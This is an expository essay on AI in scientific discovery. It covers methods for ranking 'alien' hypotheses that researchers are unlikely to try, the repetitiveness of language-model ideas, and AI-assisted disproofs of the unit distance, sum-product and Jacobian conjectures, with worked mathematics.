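An engineer who wants a better radio filter can tell a program what to look for, but scientists sometimes miss a good idea because nobody in their field knows enough to look for it. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson found such an idea by comparing two groups of medical papers. One group linked Raynaud's disorder, which restricts circulation to the fingers and toes, to thick blood. The other showed that fish oil makes blood thinner. No paper had connected these findings. Swanson used them to propose that fish oil might relieve Raynaud's, and later experiments supported him.

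Anyone could have understood this idea, but it was unavailable because two groups of researchers each held only part of the knowledge behind it. Two teams have since tried to find such ideas systematically by modelling both what scientists know and what their papers report.

### Predicting scientists, then avoiding them

Sourati and Evans (2021), in *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences*, began by predicting what scientists would discover next. They built a network in which each paper connects its authors with the materials and properties it mentions. One such property is ferroelectricity, a reversible electric polarisation that is useful in sensors. To find materials that might have it, their program takes a random walk through the network:

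1. Pick a random paper that mentions the property.
2. Pick an author or a material from that paper.
3. Pick another paper with the same author or material, and carry on for up to 20 steps.

The program takes 250,000 of these walks from each property. Researchers who study the property probably know about the materials that often appear near it in the walks, either from their own work or from their co-authors.

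Including authors made the predictions much better than using only the text did. For three energy-related properties, it roughly doubled the share of suggested materials that later papers linked to the property. For COVID-19, it raised the share of suggested drugs that entered a clinical trial within a year from 10% to between 36 and 38%. A drug counted as a success if it entered a trial, whatever the result, so the program was predicting which drugs researchers would test, not which would work.

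The same information can steer a search away from what researchers are likely to try. For this, Sourati and Evans (2022), in *Complementary artificial intelligence designed to augment human discovery*, replaced the random walk with a simpler measure, the length of the shortest path through the network from a material to the property. They gave each material a score

$$w D + (1-|w|)\,P,$$

where $D$ is that distance and $P$ is plausibility, measured by how similarly papers use the names of the material and the property. Both are on a standard scale. A negative $w$ favours materials that researchers are close to, zero ignores the researchers, and a positive $w$ favours "alien" hypotheses, which are far from anyone working on the property.

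Sourati and Evans gave the program only papers from before 2001, or before 2020 for COVID-19. It chose 50 materials or drugs for each property and each value of $w$, and they checked which ones people later reached. As $w$ rose, people reached fewer of them, and for most properties, including 70% of the diseases other than COVID-19, they took longer to reach the ones they did. For COVID-19, none of the drugs it chose with a positive $w$ had entered a trial by August 2021, although 279 of the roughly 4,000 drugs in the pool had.

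A drug or material that nobody has tried may not work, so Sourati and Evans judged how promising their hypotheses were with calculations that had played no part in choosing them. For thermoelectric materials, which turn heat into electricity, they used a quantum-mechanical estimate of electrical performance. For diseases, they measured how close a drug's target proteins were to the proteins involved in the disease on a map of protein interactions. They had such scores for 178 of the 404 properties they studied.

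If researchers always tested the most promising candidates first, steering away from the ones they were likely to test should lead to worse candidates. On average, scores didn't drop until $w$ reached about 0.4, though the share of candidates that people discovered began to fall at values well below that. At moderate values of $w$, some scores were higher than those of the materials and drugs people went on to study. The best balance was usually at values of $w$ between 0.2 and 0.3.

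This is good evidence that researchers crowd together and leave plausible candidates untested, but much weaker evidence that the candidates are useful. A drug can act on proteins near a disease without helping patients. The calculations also rest on accepted theory, so they can't identify a hypothesis that is good because the theory is wrong. Researchers hadn't tried and failed with most of these candidates, so the candidates aren't examples of stalled problems. Sourati and Evans don't report any new material or treatment that came from the alien list.

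### Ranking 3.35 million combinations

*The Alien Space of Science* applies a similar method to research on language models. Artiles and colleagues collected 16,068 conference papers from 2017 to 2025 and had a language model break each one into short statements about its methods. One statement, for example, explains why a single neuron in a network may respond to several unrelated things. They then grouped similar statements into 273 idea units, and the average paper used between three and four of them.

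Two small models then score any combination of units. The coherence model has learned which units tend to appear in the same paper. The availability model has learned to match a few of a researcher's units to the rest of that researcher's work. To score a new combination, the availability model finds the ten best-matching researchers out of 39,791 and takes the median of their scores. Using the median prevents one researcher with unusually broad work from making an idea look available to a whole community. The broadest researcher had used 145 of the 273 units.

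The ranking formula is

$$F = (1-w)\,z_C + w\,z_U,$$

where $z_C$ is how many standard deviations a combination is above average in coherence and $z_U$ is the same for unavailability. When $w$ is positive, this has the same form as Sourati and Evans's score. Three invented combinations show how the ranking depends on $w$.

| Combination | $z_C$ | $z_U$ | $F$ at $w=0$ | $F$ at $w=0.7$ | $F$ at $w=1$ |
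|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2 | −1 | 2 | −0.1 | −1 |
| Unusual but sensible | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.35 | 1.5 |
| Nonsense | −3 | 2 | −3 | 0.5 | 2 |

The familiar combination ranks first if the score counts only coherence, and the nonsensical one does if it counts only unavailability. The unusual but sensible combination ranks first at 0.7, the setting that Artiles and colleagues chose after a separate test. They ranked all 3,353,896 possible sets of three units, kept the top 300, and had the language model Claude Opus 4.7 write each one up as a research idea.

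For comparison, they asked Claude and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose their own combinations from the same list of units, and drew others at random. Claude wrote up all of these too. Ten raters with postgraduate degrees in machine learning or computer science then each judged one idea from each source without knowing where it came from. The alien ideas and Claude's own tied for overall quality at 4.03, ahead of the random ones at 3.75 and Gemini's at 3.68. The alien ideas were rated highest for novelty and feasibility, and Claude's for coherence and promise.

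With ten ratings per source, these differences could easily be due to chance. Random combinations also did better than Gemini's, which is odd. Claude may be able to make almost any three units sound like a reasonable project. If so, ratings of short proposals are a poor measure of the combinations themselves.

In a further test, an automated system ran small experiments on ten ideas from each source and wrote reports. Another language model, GPT-5.5, compared the reports without knowing which source the ideas came from, and on average ranked those on the alien ideas slightly above those on Claude's. It agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other only 58%. Since experts disagree this often, a small lead in the rankings is not strong evidence of better research.

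### What later papers can show

Artiles and colleagues also tested whether their scores could predict which combinations of ideas would appear in later papers. They rebuilt everything using only papers from before 2025, which gave 191 idea units and 1,143,135 possible sets of three. They then compared the 10,000 highest-ranked sets with the 2,424 sets that appeared in papers from 2025. A random list of 10,000 sets would have contained about 21 of those 2,424.

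| Weight on unavailability | All 2025 combinations found | Strictly new combinations found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 762 (35.9 times chance) | 29 (2.35 times chance) |
| 0.4 | 453 (21.4 times chance) | 40 (3.24 times chance) |
| 0.6 | 31 (1.5 times chance) | 16 (1.3 times chance) |

A combination is strictly new if its three units had never appeared together in an earlier paper in the collection. The figure of 35.9 times chance comes from coherence alone, with no attempt to avoid combinations people were likely to think of. Nearly all of those 762 combinations had appeared before, so the figure mostly reflects researchers reusing combinations that had already worked.

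The figure of 3.24 times chance is more relevant to unavailable ideas. It shows that the scores partly predict which new combinations researchers will find worth publishing, and that a moderate weight on unavailability helps. But only 40 of the 10,000 suggestions were strictly new combinations that appeared in 2025. At a weight of 0.6, the list did only slightly better than chance, and the ideas that people rated came from an even higher weight, 0.7.

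Even a much better result would not show that the method finds ideas people would miss, because within a year people had proposed every combination it recovered. A program would score zero on this test whether it listed only nonsense or only excellent ideas that nobody would ever have. The poor results at high weights could therefore reflect nonsense or good ideas that people would miss. The untested COVID-19 drugs could also be either.

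A separate test gives some evidence that the availability score measures what researchers are likely to think of. Artiles and colleagues took 2,779 authors who were new to the collection in 2025 and, for each one, hid three units that the author had used, but never together. Given the rest of the author's work, the model ranked that author's hidden set above another author's about two-thirds of the time, compared with half for guessing. The score is therefore only a rough guide to what a person could think of. Publications also leave out much of what researchers know, including their failed attempts, so several people may have already tried and dropped an idea that looks unavailable.

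The direct test would be to pursue many of these ideas properly, alongside ordinary ones, and see which produce useful results. Artiles and colleagues say such evidence will take years to collect. Two of them co-founded Tiptree Systems, which funded the work and sells research-discovery tools, so an independent test would be especially useful.

### Why ordinary language models repeat popular ideas

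Searching away from the crowd matters more because the ideas language models propose on their own can be repetitive. When Artiles and colleagues asked Claude 300 separate times for a novel and feasible combination, its answers were about as varied as 56 completely different ideas. Gemini's were about as varied as 97, and the 300 alien ideas were about as varied as 225. Claude and Gemini both kept choosing ideas about interpretability, a popular topic concerned with what happens inside a neural network.

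When Claude produced all 300 ideas in one answer and could see what it had already suggested, the figure rose from 56 to 198. Many of these ideas were still close variants, since 82% shared at least two of their three units with another idea on the list, compared with 51% of the alien ones. So part of the sameness comes from asking identical copies of a model the same question separately, and users can easily reduce it.

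Two of Claude's ten ideas began as interpretability projects, but after the automated system developed the ideas, eight of the final reports were about interpretability. None of the alien ideas shifted toward interpretability. If this pattern is general, an unusual idea may not stay unusual once a language model refines it.

Models from different companies also resemble one another. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), a position paper, reports an experiment in which 12 leading models from four providers proposed hypotheses in two natural sciences. The hypotheses were similar in meaning, even on open-ended tasks. Using several companies' models may therefore add less variety than using several people.

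A much larger study suggests that AI use is associated with narrower research even when people choose the topics. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. They trained a language model to identify papers that had used AI, and checked its classifications against experts' labels. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But AI use was also associated with a 4.63% narrower range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists.

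The individual advantages are probably not all due to AI, because ambitious or well-funded scientists may adopt it sooner. The narrowing also has a different cause from the similarity of chatbot ideas. Most of the papers predate modern language models, and the AI tools of that time worked best on questions with plenty of data, so researchers moved towards those questions. A 4.63% reduction is small compared with the difference in output, and a slightly narrower field that produces far more could still advance faster. Ideas that lie between fields or in areas with little data are at greater risk of being neglected.

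### Who chooses the problem

Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, argue that AI has been solving only the "easy problem" of science. In an easy problem, a scientist has already chosen the inputs, the outputs and how to score the answer. The "hard problem" is deciding what to study and what a good theory of it would have to explain. Easy problems in this sense can still take a lot of work, and one of their examples is predicting protein structure.

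They illustrate the difference with STAHLp, a 1986 program that "discovered" oxygen. Its designers gave it two contradictory statements about mercury and the powder that forms when mercury is heated, and the program resolved the contradiction by adding oxygen to one of them. The chemist Antoine Lavoisier, by contrast, had to decide that air belonged in chemistry before the relevant facts existed in a usable form. Most chemists in continental Europe didn't think air took part in chemical reactions, so they rarely measured it.

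Battleday and Gershman see a similar human decision as part of the AlphaFold 2 breakthrough. Its developers chose to predict only a protein's final shape and not how the chain folds, which let them use evolutionary data.

This objection still applies to most of the results of 2026, because people posed the mathematical problems that AI systems have settled, and engineers chose the targets for chips and detectors. The computer scientist Ross King built Adam, a robot that in 2009 formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to decide between them, ran the experiments and revised the hypotheses based on the results. Even so, in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) considers people better at telling important questions from merely tractable ones.

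The search for alien ideas is a partial exception, since it suggests directions that no person named. But people chose the field, the papers and how strongly to favor ideas that scientists are unlikely to propose, and the program can only combine units that are already in the literature. A similar program trained on the chemistry of the 1760s could have proposed new combinations of accepted ideas about metals and fire, but it couldn't have included air if the papers had left it out.

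AI could still solve stalled problems, because people have already posed them. But if it can't find good new questions, the result will be closer to a one-off gain than to a lasting rise in the growth rate, unless people keep supplying well-posed questions. Battleday and Gershman don't claim that this limit is permanent. They say the "AI Scientist", an automated system from 2024, arguably addressed the hard problem, though most of its ideas were small changes to existing programs.

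### Could a language model have sided with Galileo?

The other objection applies to solving problems as well as choosing them. Felin and Holweg argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that AI predicts from past data, whereas people can form a theory that the data don't yet support and then run experiments to test it. Their example is a hypothetical language model trained on everything written by 1633. They argue that its output would describe Galileo's view that the Earth goes round the Sun as a delusion, because almost all of the training text would have placed the Earth at the centre of the universe, and the Earth-centred system predicted the planets' movements well. The output would be more likely to support astrology, which respected astronomers had defended in print.

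Felin and Holweg conclude that language models can't produce new knowledge, apart from random flukes. They were writing about the models of early 2024 and allow that later systems might be different. As evidence, they point out that models did much worse on familiar reasoning puzzles after slight changes in wording. They also cite a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet designed in 2019 to test whether a system can solve problems it hasn't seen before. By July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 on the original version, so memorised answers are no longer a good explanation of what the best models can do.

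The results of 2026 also count against the broader claim. An AI system disproved a long-standing conjecture in geometry with tools from a distant branch of mathematics, rather than restating the usual view. A system needn't choose answers by how often they appear in past texts if something else can check them, as AlphaEvolve's evaluator does. A new answer that passes a reliable test adds to knowledge even if the system found it by chance.

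Felin and Holweg have a stronger case about which ideas a model will suggest first. The repeated interpretability projects show the pull towards common ideas that they describe. Artiles and colleagues weakened this pull by adding a score for unavailability, so it is not a fixed limit. Their test with papers from before 2025 was in effect a small version of the 1633 experiment. At the right setting, their method found new combinations at more than three times the rate expected by chance.

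However, combining three known methods is a much smaller step than rejecting the idea that the Earth is the centre of the universe. In mathematics, a proof can settle a question even if every earlier text suggested the opposite answer. Galileo had no such proof, and an AI system in his position would have had to judge an unpopular theory before the decisive evidence existed. The successes of 2026 in mathematics and engineering don't test that ability, because researchers in those fields can usually check an answer soon after someone proposes it.

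## The unit distance problem: a disproof from a distant branch of mathematics

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He believed that a rescaled square grid came close to the maximum, and for almost 80 years nobody found anything much better. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had proved him wrong. The company was testing this general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős's problems.

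The unit distance problem had stalled, even though Erdős had offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues checked and simplified the proof, and each added comments. Noga Alon, who heard Erdős mention the problem in many lectures, thinks every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about it.

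### Counting pairs in a grid

Placing $n$ points one unit apart in a straight line gives $n-1$ pairs at distance 1, and a square grid with unit spacing gives about $2n$. A grid can give more if we count pairs at a longer distance, then shrink the grid until that distance is one unit. Before shrinking, a point well inside the grid has 4 others at distance 1 but 8 at distance √5, because moving 1 across and 2 up covers the same distance as moving 2 across and 1 up.

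| Distance | Steps of this length | Pairs in a 10 × 10 grid | Pairs in a 100 × 100 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 180 | 19,800 |
| √5 | 8 | 288 | 38,808 |
| √65 | 16 | 144 | 72,144 |
| √1105 | 32 | 0 | 98,176 |

The squared distances are 1, then 5, then 5 × 13, then 5 × 13 × 17, and each new prime doubles the number of steps. We can see why by treating each grid point as a *Gaussian integer*, a number $a+bi$ in which $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1. Its squared distance from the origin is $(a+bi)(a-bi) = a^2+b^2$. The number 5 factors into $(2+i)(2-i)$, and 13 factors into $(3+2i)(3-2i)$. Choosing one factor of each and multiplying them gives a step of length √65, such as $(2+i)(3+2i) = 4+7i$. There are four such products, and each can be rotated to point in four directions, which makes 16 steps.

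Only primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 factor in this way, and each one is larger than the last. The steps therefore get longer as they multiply, and the grid has to grow to hold them. Erdős found the best balance, which gives about

$$n^{1 + c/\log\log n}$$

pairs, where $c$ can be close to $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. As $n$ grows, the extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero, though extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do better than an exponent that falls to 1.

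In 1984, Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved an upper limit of a constant times $n^{4/3}$, which is still the best known. That left plenty of room for a better arrangement, but mathematicians had several reasons to doubt that one existed. Larry Guth and Nets Katz had proved one consequence of Erdős's conjecture, that $n$ points must determine nearly $n$ different distances. Other researchers had shown that the conjecture holds for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane. Ordinary distance turned out to be an exception because of its connection with multiplying complex numbers.

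### How the disproof works

Bloom (2026), in *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields*, explains the idea with a simpler puzzle. (This is Thomas Bloom the mathematician, not the economist who studied computer chips.) Adding pairs from the set 0, 2, 3, 4, 7, 11, 12 and 14 gives 26 different sums, while subtracting them gives 25 differences. This small gap grows in higher dimensions. The points in $d$-dimensional space whose coordinates all come from this set have $26^d$ sums and $25^d$ differences. Since $26 \approx 25^{1.012}$, the number of sums is about the number of differences raised to the power 1.012, however large $d$ is.

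Unit distances need a similar advantage in every dimension, but the points have to end up in a plane. Number systems called *algebraic number fields* make this possible. Consider the numbers

$$a + bi + c\sqrt3 + di\sqrt3,$$

where $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are whole numbers. It takes four whole numbers to specify one of these, so they form a four-dimensional grid, and the system has *degree* 4. The Gaussian integers have degree 2. Yet each of these numbers is also a single complex number, and so a point in the plane.

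Any disc contains infinitely many such points, so the proof can't take all of them. It takes only those whose size stays within a fixed limit both with √3 and with −√3 in its place. Systems of higher degree have more of these replacements, and the proof limits the size under all of them. It also uses systems with a symmetry that ensures a step of length 1 under one replacement has length 1 under every other. A step from a point far enough inside the boundary then always lands on another point in the set.

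In a system of degree $D$, a suitable prime splits into $D$ factors instead of 2. These form $D/2$ mirror-image pairs, and choosing one factor from each pair gives $2^{D/2}$ possible steps from a single prime. In *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), Terence Tao gives a rough calculation of the effect. With $t$ primes of about size $T$, there are about $2^{Dt/2}$ steps from each point and $n \approx T^{Dt/2}$ points, so the number of pairs is about

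$$n \cdot 2^{Dt/2} \approx n^{1 + \log 2/\log T}.$$

Erdős kept the degree at 2 and used more and more primes. This made $T$ grow, so the gain in the exponent shrank to zero. OpenAI's proof keeps the primes fixed and increases the degree, so $T$ stays the same and the gain does not shrink.

The calculation leaves out a serious difficulty. In most number systems, the "factors" of a prime are collections of numbers called ideals, and a choice of ideals need not correspond to any actual number. The choices fall into classes, and only choices in the same class can be combined to give a real step. With a million choices and a thousand classes, at least one class contains at least a thousand choices. The argument therefore works as long as the number of classes grows more slowly than the number of choices.

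A quantity called the *discriminant* limits the number of classes. It also measures how thinly the system's whole numbers are spread, which affects how many points fit within the size limits. If we build larger systems by adding the square roots of more and more primes, the discriminant grows too fast for the full result. The proof needs an infinite sequence of systems in which the discriminant grows no faster than some constant raised to the power $D$ and the chosen primes always split completely. Number theorists already knew how to construct such sequences, called *infinite class field towers*, from a theorem that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich published in 1964.

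OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* proves that for some fixed $\delta > 0$, there are infinitely many $n$ for which $n$ points in the plane can have at least $n^{1+\delta}$ unit-distance pairs. The model's proof used several primes. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, noticed that powers of the factors of one prime were enough, and the simplified proof uses only the prime 101.

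### A gain that begins at enormous sizes

The simplified proof gives $\delta \approx 6.24 \times 10^{-38}$. It guarantees about $\tfrac12 n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, which doesn't exceed the $n-1$ pairs in a straight line until $n$ has about $5 \times 10^{36}$ digits.

The nine mathematicians weren't trying to make the exponent large. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, did try, and reached $n^{1.014}$. He used many small primes, including some that split only partly, and a sharper limit on the number of classes. In his construction, each unit of degree multiplies the steps from a point by about 49 and the number of points by at most about $3 \times 10^{119}$. The gain in the exponent is

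$$\frac{\log 49}{\log (3\times 10^{119})} \approx 0.014.$$

This construction overtakes the grid when $n$ has roughly $10^{21}$ digits, an estimate we get by setting $0.014$ equal to $0.69/\log\log n$. By July the best exponent Tao reported was about 1.0358, which lowers the estimate to around 100 million digits. Both estimates assume the formula for the grid is exact, but no plausible correction would make $n$ small enough for a computer to handle, so nobody could have found this kind of counterexample by drawing points or examining small cases.

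### Why people missed it

Many people did not look for a counterexample because they wrongly believed the conjecture was true. Bloom thinks most of the effort went into proving it, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers says he never thought of trying to disprove it. Guth and Katz's result had made him expect that a proof would eventually follow.

The knowledge was also split between fields. Two of the nine, Melanie Matchett Wood and Arul Shankar, know the relevant number theory well but had never heard of the problem. Bloom knew the problem well, but writes that a month earlier he hadn't known much algebraic number theory.

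Neither explanation fits Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist who had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number fields of limited degree. He had thought of increasing the degree, but in Alon and colleagues he calls this "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often doesn't work. Sawin explains that if the degree stays fixed, every number field gives essentially the same bound as Erdős's grid, so nothing suggests that a different field would help, or that an infinite sequence of them would.

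Bloom concludes that somebody needed to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove the conjecture, persist with other number fields, and know enough about class field towers to finish. If, for illustration, one suitable mathematician in ten met each condition, independently of the others, one in 10,000 would meet all four. Tsimerman's experience makes me think that reluctance to spend months on an unlikely idea mattered as much as the other two obstacles, although one brief attempt is weak evidence.

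OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* gives some idea of how the model got past these obstacles, but it is an edited summary and can't show exactly how the model reached its answer. Early on, the model tried adding together every possible selection of $d$ unit-length steps in different directions. This gives $2^d$ points, each with $d$ neighbours at unit distance. With 13 steps there are 8,192 points and 53,248 pairs, or about 6.5 pairs per point, compared with 9.8 for the 100 × 100 grid above. The model also tried evenly spaced points on a circle and number systems of fixed degree, but neither beat the grid.

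It then considered whether the best arrangements might require number systems of enormous degree. It first treated the high degree as a nuisance that made the arrangements hard to analyse, then suggested that it might itself produce counterexamples, and concluded, "Number fields deserve a closer look." Shankar says that most of the model's reasoning went into trying to build a counterexample, and that it worked through the proof methodically once it reached the crucial idea.

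Mathematicians do these things too, but the model was more willing to keep trying unlikely constructions and could draw on more fields than most individuals. Wood believes that a group with the nine mathematicians' expertise would have found a counterexample if it had spent as much time looking for one as the nine spent studying the proof. Nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked to check the proof, says it quickly convinced him. Tsimerman warns, however, that a finished proof always makes its ideas look more obvious than they were.

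Gowers suggests a way to measure how hard such a proof is to find. Imagine giving an expert the shortest set of hints that would let them reconstruct it. If the hints take $k$ bits of information and the expert then needs time $t$, the difficulty is roughly

$$2^k + t,$$

because an expert with no hints could try all $2^k$ possibilities. Here, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, generalise the best known construction, and then increase the degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that this is a fairly short list, and that the proof by Guth and Katz would have needed a much longer one. AI may therefore have an advantage on problems that need few hints but a great deal of patience. He doesn't expect AI to stay limited to such problems.

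One success also gives little evidence of how often the model fails. Wood points out that the announcement doesn't show all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

### Ingredients already in the literature

Most of the number theory the model needed already existed. In 2021 Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had published class field towers in which infinitely many primes split completely, a stronger property than the proof needs. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument about choices and classes in 2007. Other researchers had used class field towers to construct error-correcting codes and to pack spheres efficiently in many dimensions.

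Alon and colleagues say that letting the degree grow without limit is a novel part of the argument. High-dimensional lattices are a natural choice in coding and sphere packing, where high dimensions are part of the problem from the start, but nothing in a question about points in a plane suggests using them. Wood adds that the model's paper didn't properly cite the closely related work. A human author who left it out would seem not to have known about it, but a model has in some sense already seen it.

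### The sum-product conjecture

Within eleven days, people had used the same idea to disprove the *sum-product conjecture*, which also goes back to Erdős. According to this conjecture, a large set of numbers can't have both few sums and few products. Adding pairs of numbers from 1 to 10 gives only 19 different sums, but multiplying them gives 42 products. The ten powers of 2 from 1 to 512 have only 19 products but 55 sums, the most that ten numbers can have. For any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, the larger of the two counts should be at least $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ once the size $n$ of the set is large enough.

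In *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) constructed arbitrarily large sets of $n$ numbers whose pairwise sums and pairwise products each take at most $n^{2-c}$ distinct values, for a fixed $c > 0$. They multiplied numbers from a box, which have few sums, by a set of *units*, which have few products. A unit is one of the number system's whole numbers whose reciprocal is also one. For example, $2+\sqrt3$ is a unit because its reciprocal is $2-\sqrt3$.

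An earlier construction combined a range of whole numbers with a sequence such as the powers of 2, but it saved only a logarithmic factor because the powers spread out so quickly. High-degree number fields contain units that are much more densely packed. In a field of degree $d$, the new construction has at most $2^{-d}n^2$ products. Because $n$ grows only exponentially with $d$, the factor of $2^{-d}$ lowers the exponent of $n$ by a fixed amount. The amount is tiny. Bloom, Sawin and colleagues sketch a calculation that gives $c \ge 0.00000087$.

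They say OpenAI's result inspired them to look again at number fields of large degree. They discussed early ideas with the language model GPT-5.5 Pro, which suggested a short proof of one lemma, but they describe the final proof as almost entirely human.

AI systems could also find a proof, at least after people knew that one existed. Huang (2026), in *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, gave the model the statement of the theorem, told it that mathematicians had accepted a proof, and asked it to write its own. The model had no web access, and Huang used a version from April, before either disproof was public. It succeeded in 7 of 8 attempts, and in the other it identified the gap in its argument. Two of the seven proofs avoid units and need less number theory than the human one.

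Huang didn't mention number fields in the instructions, so the model made that connection by itself. But the instructions removed the doubt that had held people back. For an open question, Huang suggests asking for a proof and a disproof in separate runs, at about twice the cost. The instructions for each run would then specify which side to argue, but they couldn't assure the model that an answer exists. Without that assurance, a model might give up sooner or accept a false proof, and Huang's experiment didn't test this.

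Huang also clarifies two related claims. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic researcher, announced that a system based on Claude Mythos had proved the theorem autonomously, but did not report how often it succeeded or what it cost. An OpenAI researcher published a conversation in which GPT-5.5 Pro succeeded after a mathematician gave it the unit distance proof and told it to use the same approach.

### From one answer to a research route

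Tao's account makes the method easier for others to use. He describes an intermediate construction, found with the help of Claude Mythos, in which both the degree and the number of primes grow. It uses only square roots of ordinary primes, without class field towers, and gives $n^{1+c/\log\log\log n}$ pairs, more than the grid but fewer than OpenAI's construction. Nobody had found this more gradual path from Erdős's grid to the disproof, though Tao can easily imagine people or AI finding the intermediate version first and then improving it.

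Several groups have improved or extended the results:

- Emmerich (2026), in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates*, wrote open-source software that checked Sawin's choice of primes and other settings, then found better ones.
- The public list *Erdős unit distance exponent* records further gains, some from people working with AI, and marks several as unverified.
- *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) moves an older construction by the mathematician Imre Ruzsa into the same kind of number field.
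- Bloom, Sawin and colleagues also obtained counterexamples in several other number systems, and showed that an existing limit on the number of solutions to certain equations has the best possible dependence on one of its main variables.

The disproof has therefore opened a new research route. People have already used number fields of growing degree to answer different questions, and for the sum-product conjecture they did most of the work themselves. This is much stronger evidence of a new route than better exponents for the original problem would have been.

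This approach produces unusual examples, but it doesn't help prove that no better ones exist. Sawin shows that his form of the argument can't raise the unit distance exponent above about 1.243, still below the upper limit of 4/3. He also found serious obstacles to applying it to the number of different distances, or to unit distances in three dimensions. The sum-product conjecture remains open for ordinary whole numbers, the case that interested Erdős most. *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* (2026) shows that this kind of construction can't produce a counterexample if the number field stays fixed.

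Bloom thinks the disproof has taught mathematicians something about discrete geometry, but probably less than a proof of the conjecture would have, because the disproof introduced no powerful new geometric tools. It hasn't brought any technology closer. The new results are all in pure mathematics, and class field towers already had a possible use in error-correcting codes decades before the model applied them to points in a plane.

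## The Jacobian and cycle double cover conjectures: short answers to old questions

OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture relied on number theory that few people who study points in a plane had learned. Two problems that AI systems settled in July 2026 had much shorter answers. A single formula disproved the Jacobian conjecture of 1939, and the proof of the cycle double cover conjecture took two pages. Many able mathematicians had worked on both problems, so they may have missed these answers because they didn't look in the right places.

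### The Jacobian conjecture

A *polynomial map* turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One example is $(x, y) \mapsto (x + y^2,\ y)$. Another polynomial map, $(u, v) \mapsto (u - v^2,\ v)$, undoes it.

The *Jacobian determinant* measures how much a map stretches a small area, or a small volume in three dimensions, around each point. For a map $(f_1, f_2)$ of two variables it is

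$$\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x}\,\frac{\partial f_2}{\partial y} - \frac{\partial f_1}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial f_2}{\partial x},$$

where $\partial f/\partial x$ is the rate at which $f$ changes with $x$ while $y$ stays fixed. In the example this is $1 \cdot 1 - 2y \cdot 0 = 1$ everywhere. The map $(x^2, y)$, by contrast, has determinant $2x$. This is zero along the line $x = 0$, where the map folds the plane over, so $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ land on the same point and no map can separate them again.

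Any polynomial map with a polynomial inverse has a Jacobian determinant that is a nonzero constant. The Jacobian conjecture is the converse, that any polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse. This would mean that a polynomial map that never merges nearby points can't merge distant ones either.

According to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*, Ludwig Kraus stated the two-variable case of the Jacobian conjecture in 1884, and Ott-Heinrich Keller extended it to any number of variables in 1939. Stephen Smale put the conjecture on his 1998 list of problems for the next century. Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, both famous in the field, claimed proofs that contained subtle errors.

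On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Harvard and Anthropic, posted a three-variable map on X. With $p$ standing for $1+xy$ and $q$ for $4+3xy$, the map is

$$\begin{aligned}
f_1 &= p\,(p^2 z + q y^2),\\
f_2 &= y + 3x\,(p^2 z + q y^2),\\
f_3 &= 2x - x^2\,(3y + xz).
\end{aligned}$$

A reader can check by hand that it merges points. At $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$ almost every term vanishes, and the result is $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$. At $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$, both $p$ and $q$ equal $-\tfrac12$, so

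$$\begin{aligned}
f_1 &= -\tfrac{13}{16} + \tfrac{9}{16} = -\tfrac14,\\
f_2 &= -\tfrac32 + \tfrac{39}{8} - \tfrac{27}{8} = 0,\\
f_3 &= 2 + \tfrac92 - \tfrac{13}{2} = 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The map also sends $(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ to the same point. The determinant takes longer to check. Where $x = 0$, it reduces to $2(8y \cdot 0 - 1 \cdot 1) = -2$. Elsewhere, all the terms that contain a variable cancel, which again leaves $-2$. Adding more variables that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. The two-variable case is still open.

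According to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, Alpöge thanked his friend Akhil for asking about the problem and his "other close friend Fable" for working on it during the World Cup final. He meant Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's language model. Anthropic has since said that encouragement in the prompt helped. In a similar attempt on another problem, the encouragement was mostly messages such as "keep going". But Alpöge posted the formula without the conversation behind it, so outsiders can't tell what he suggested or how many attempts failed.

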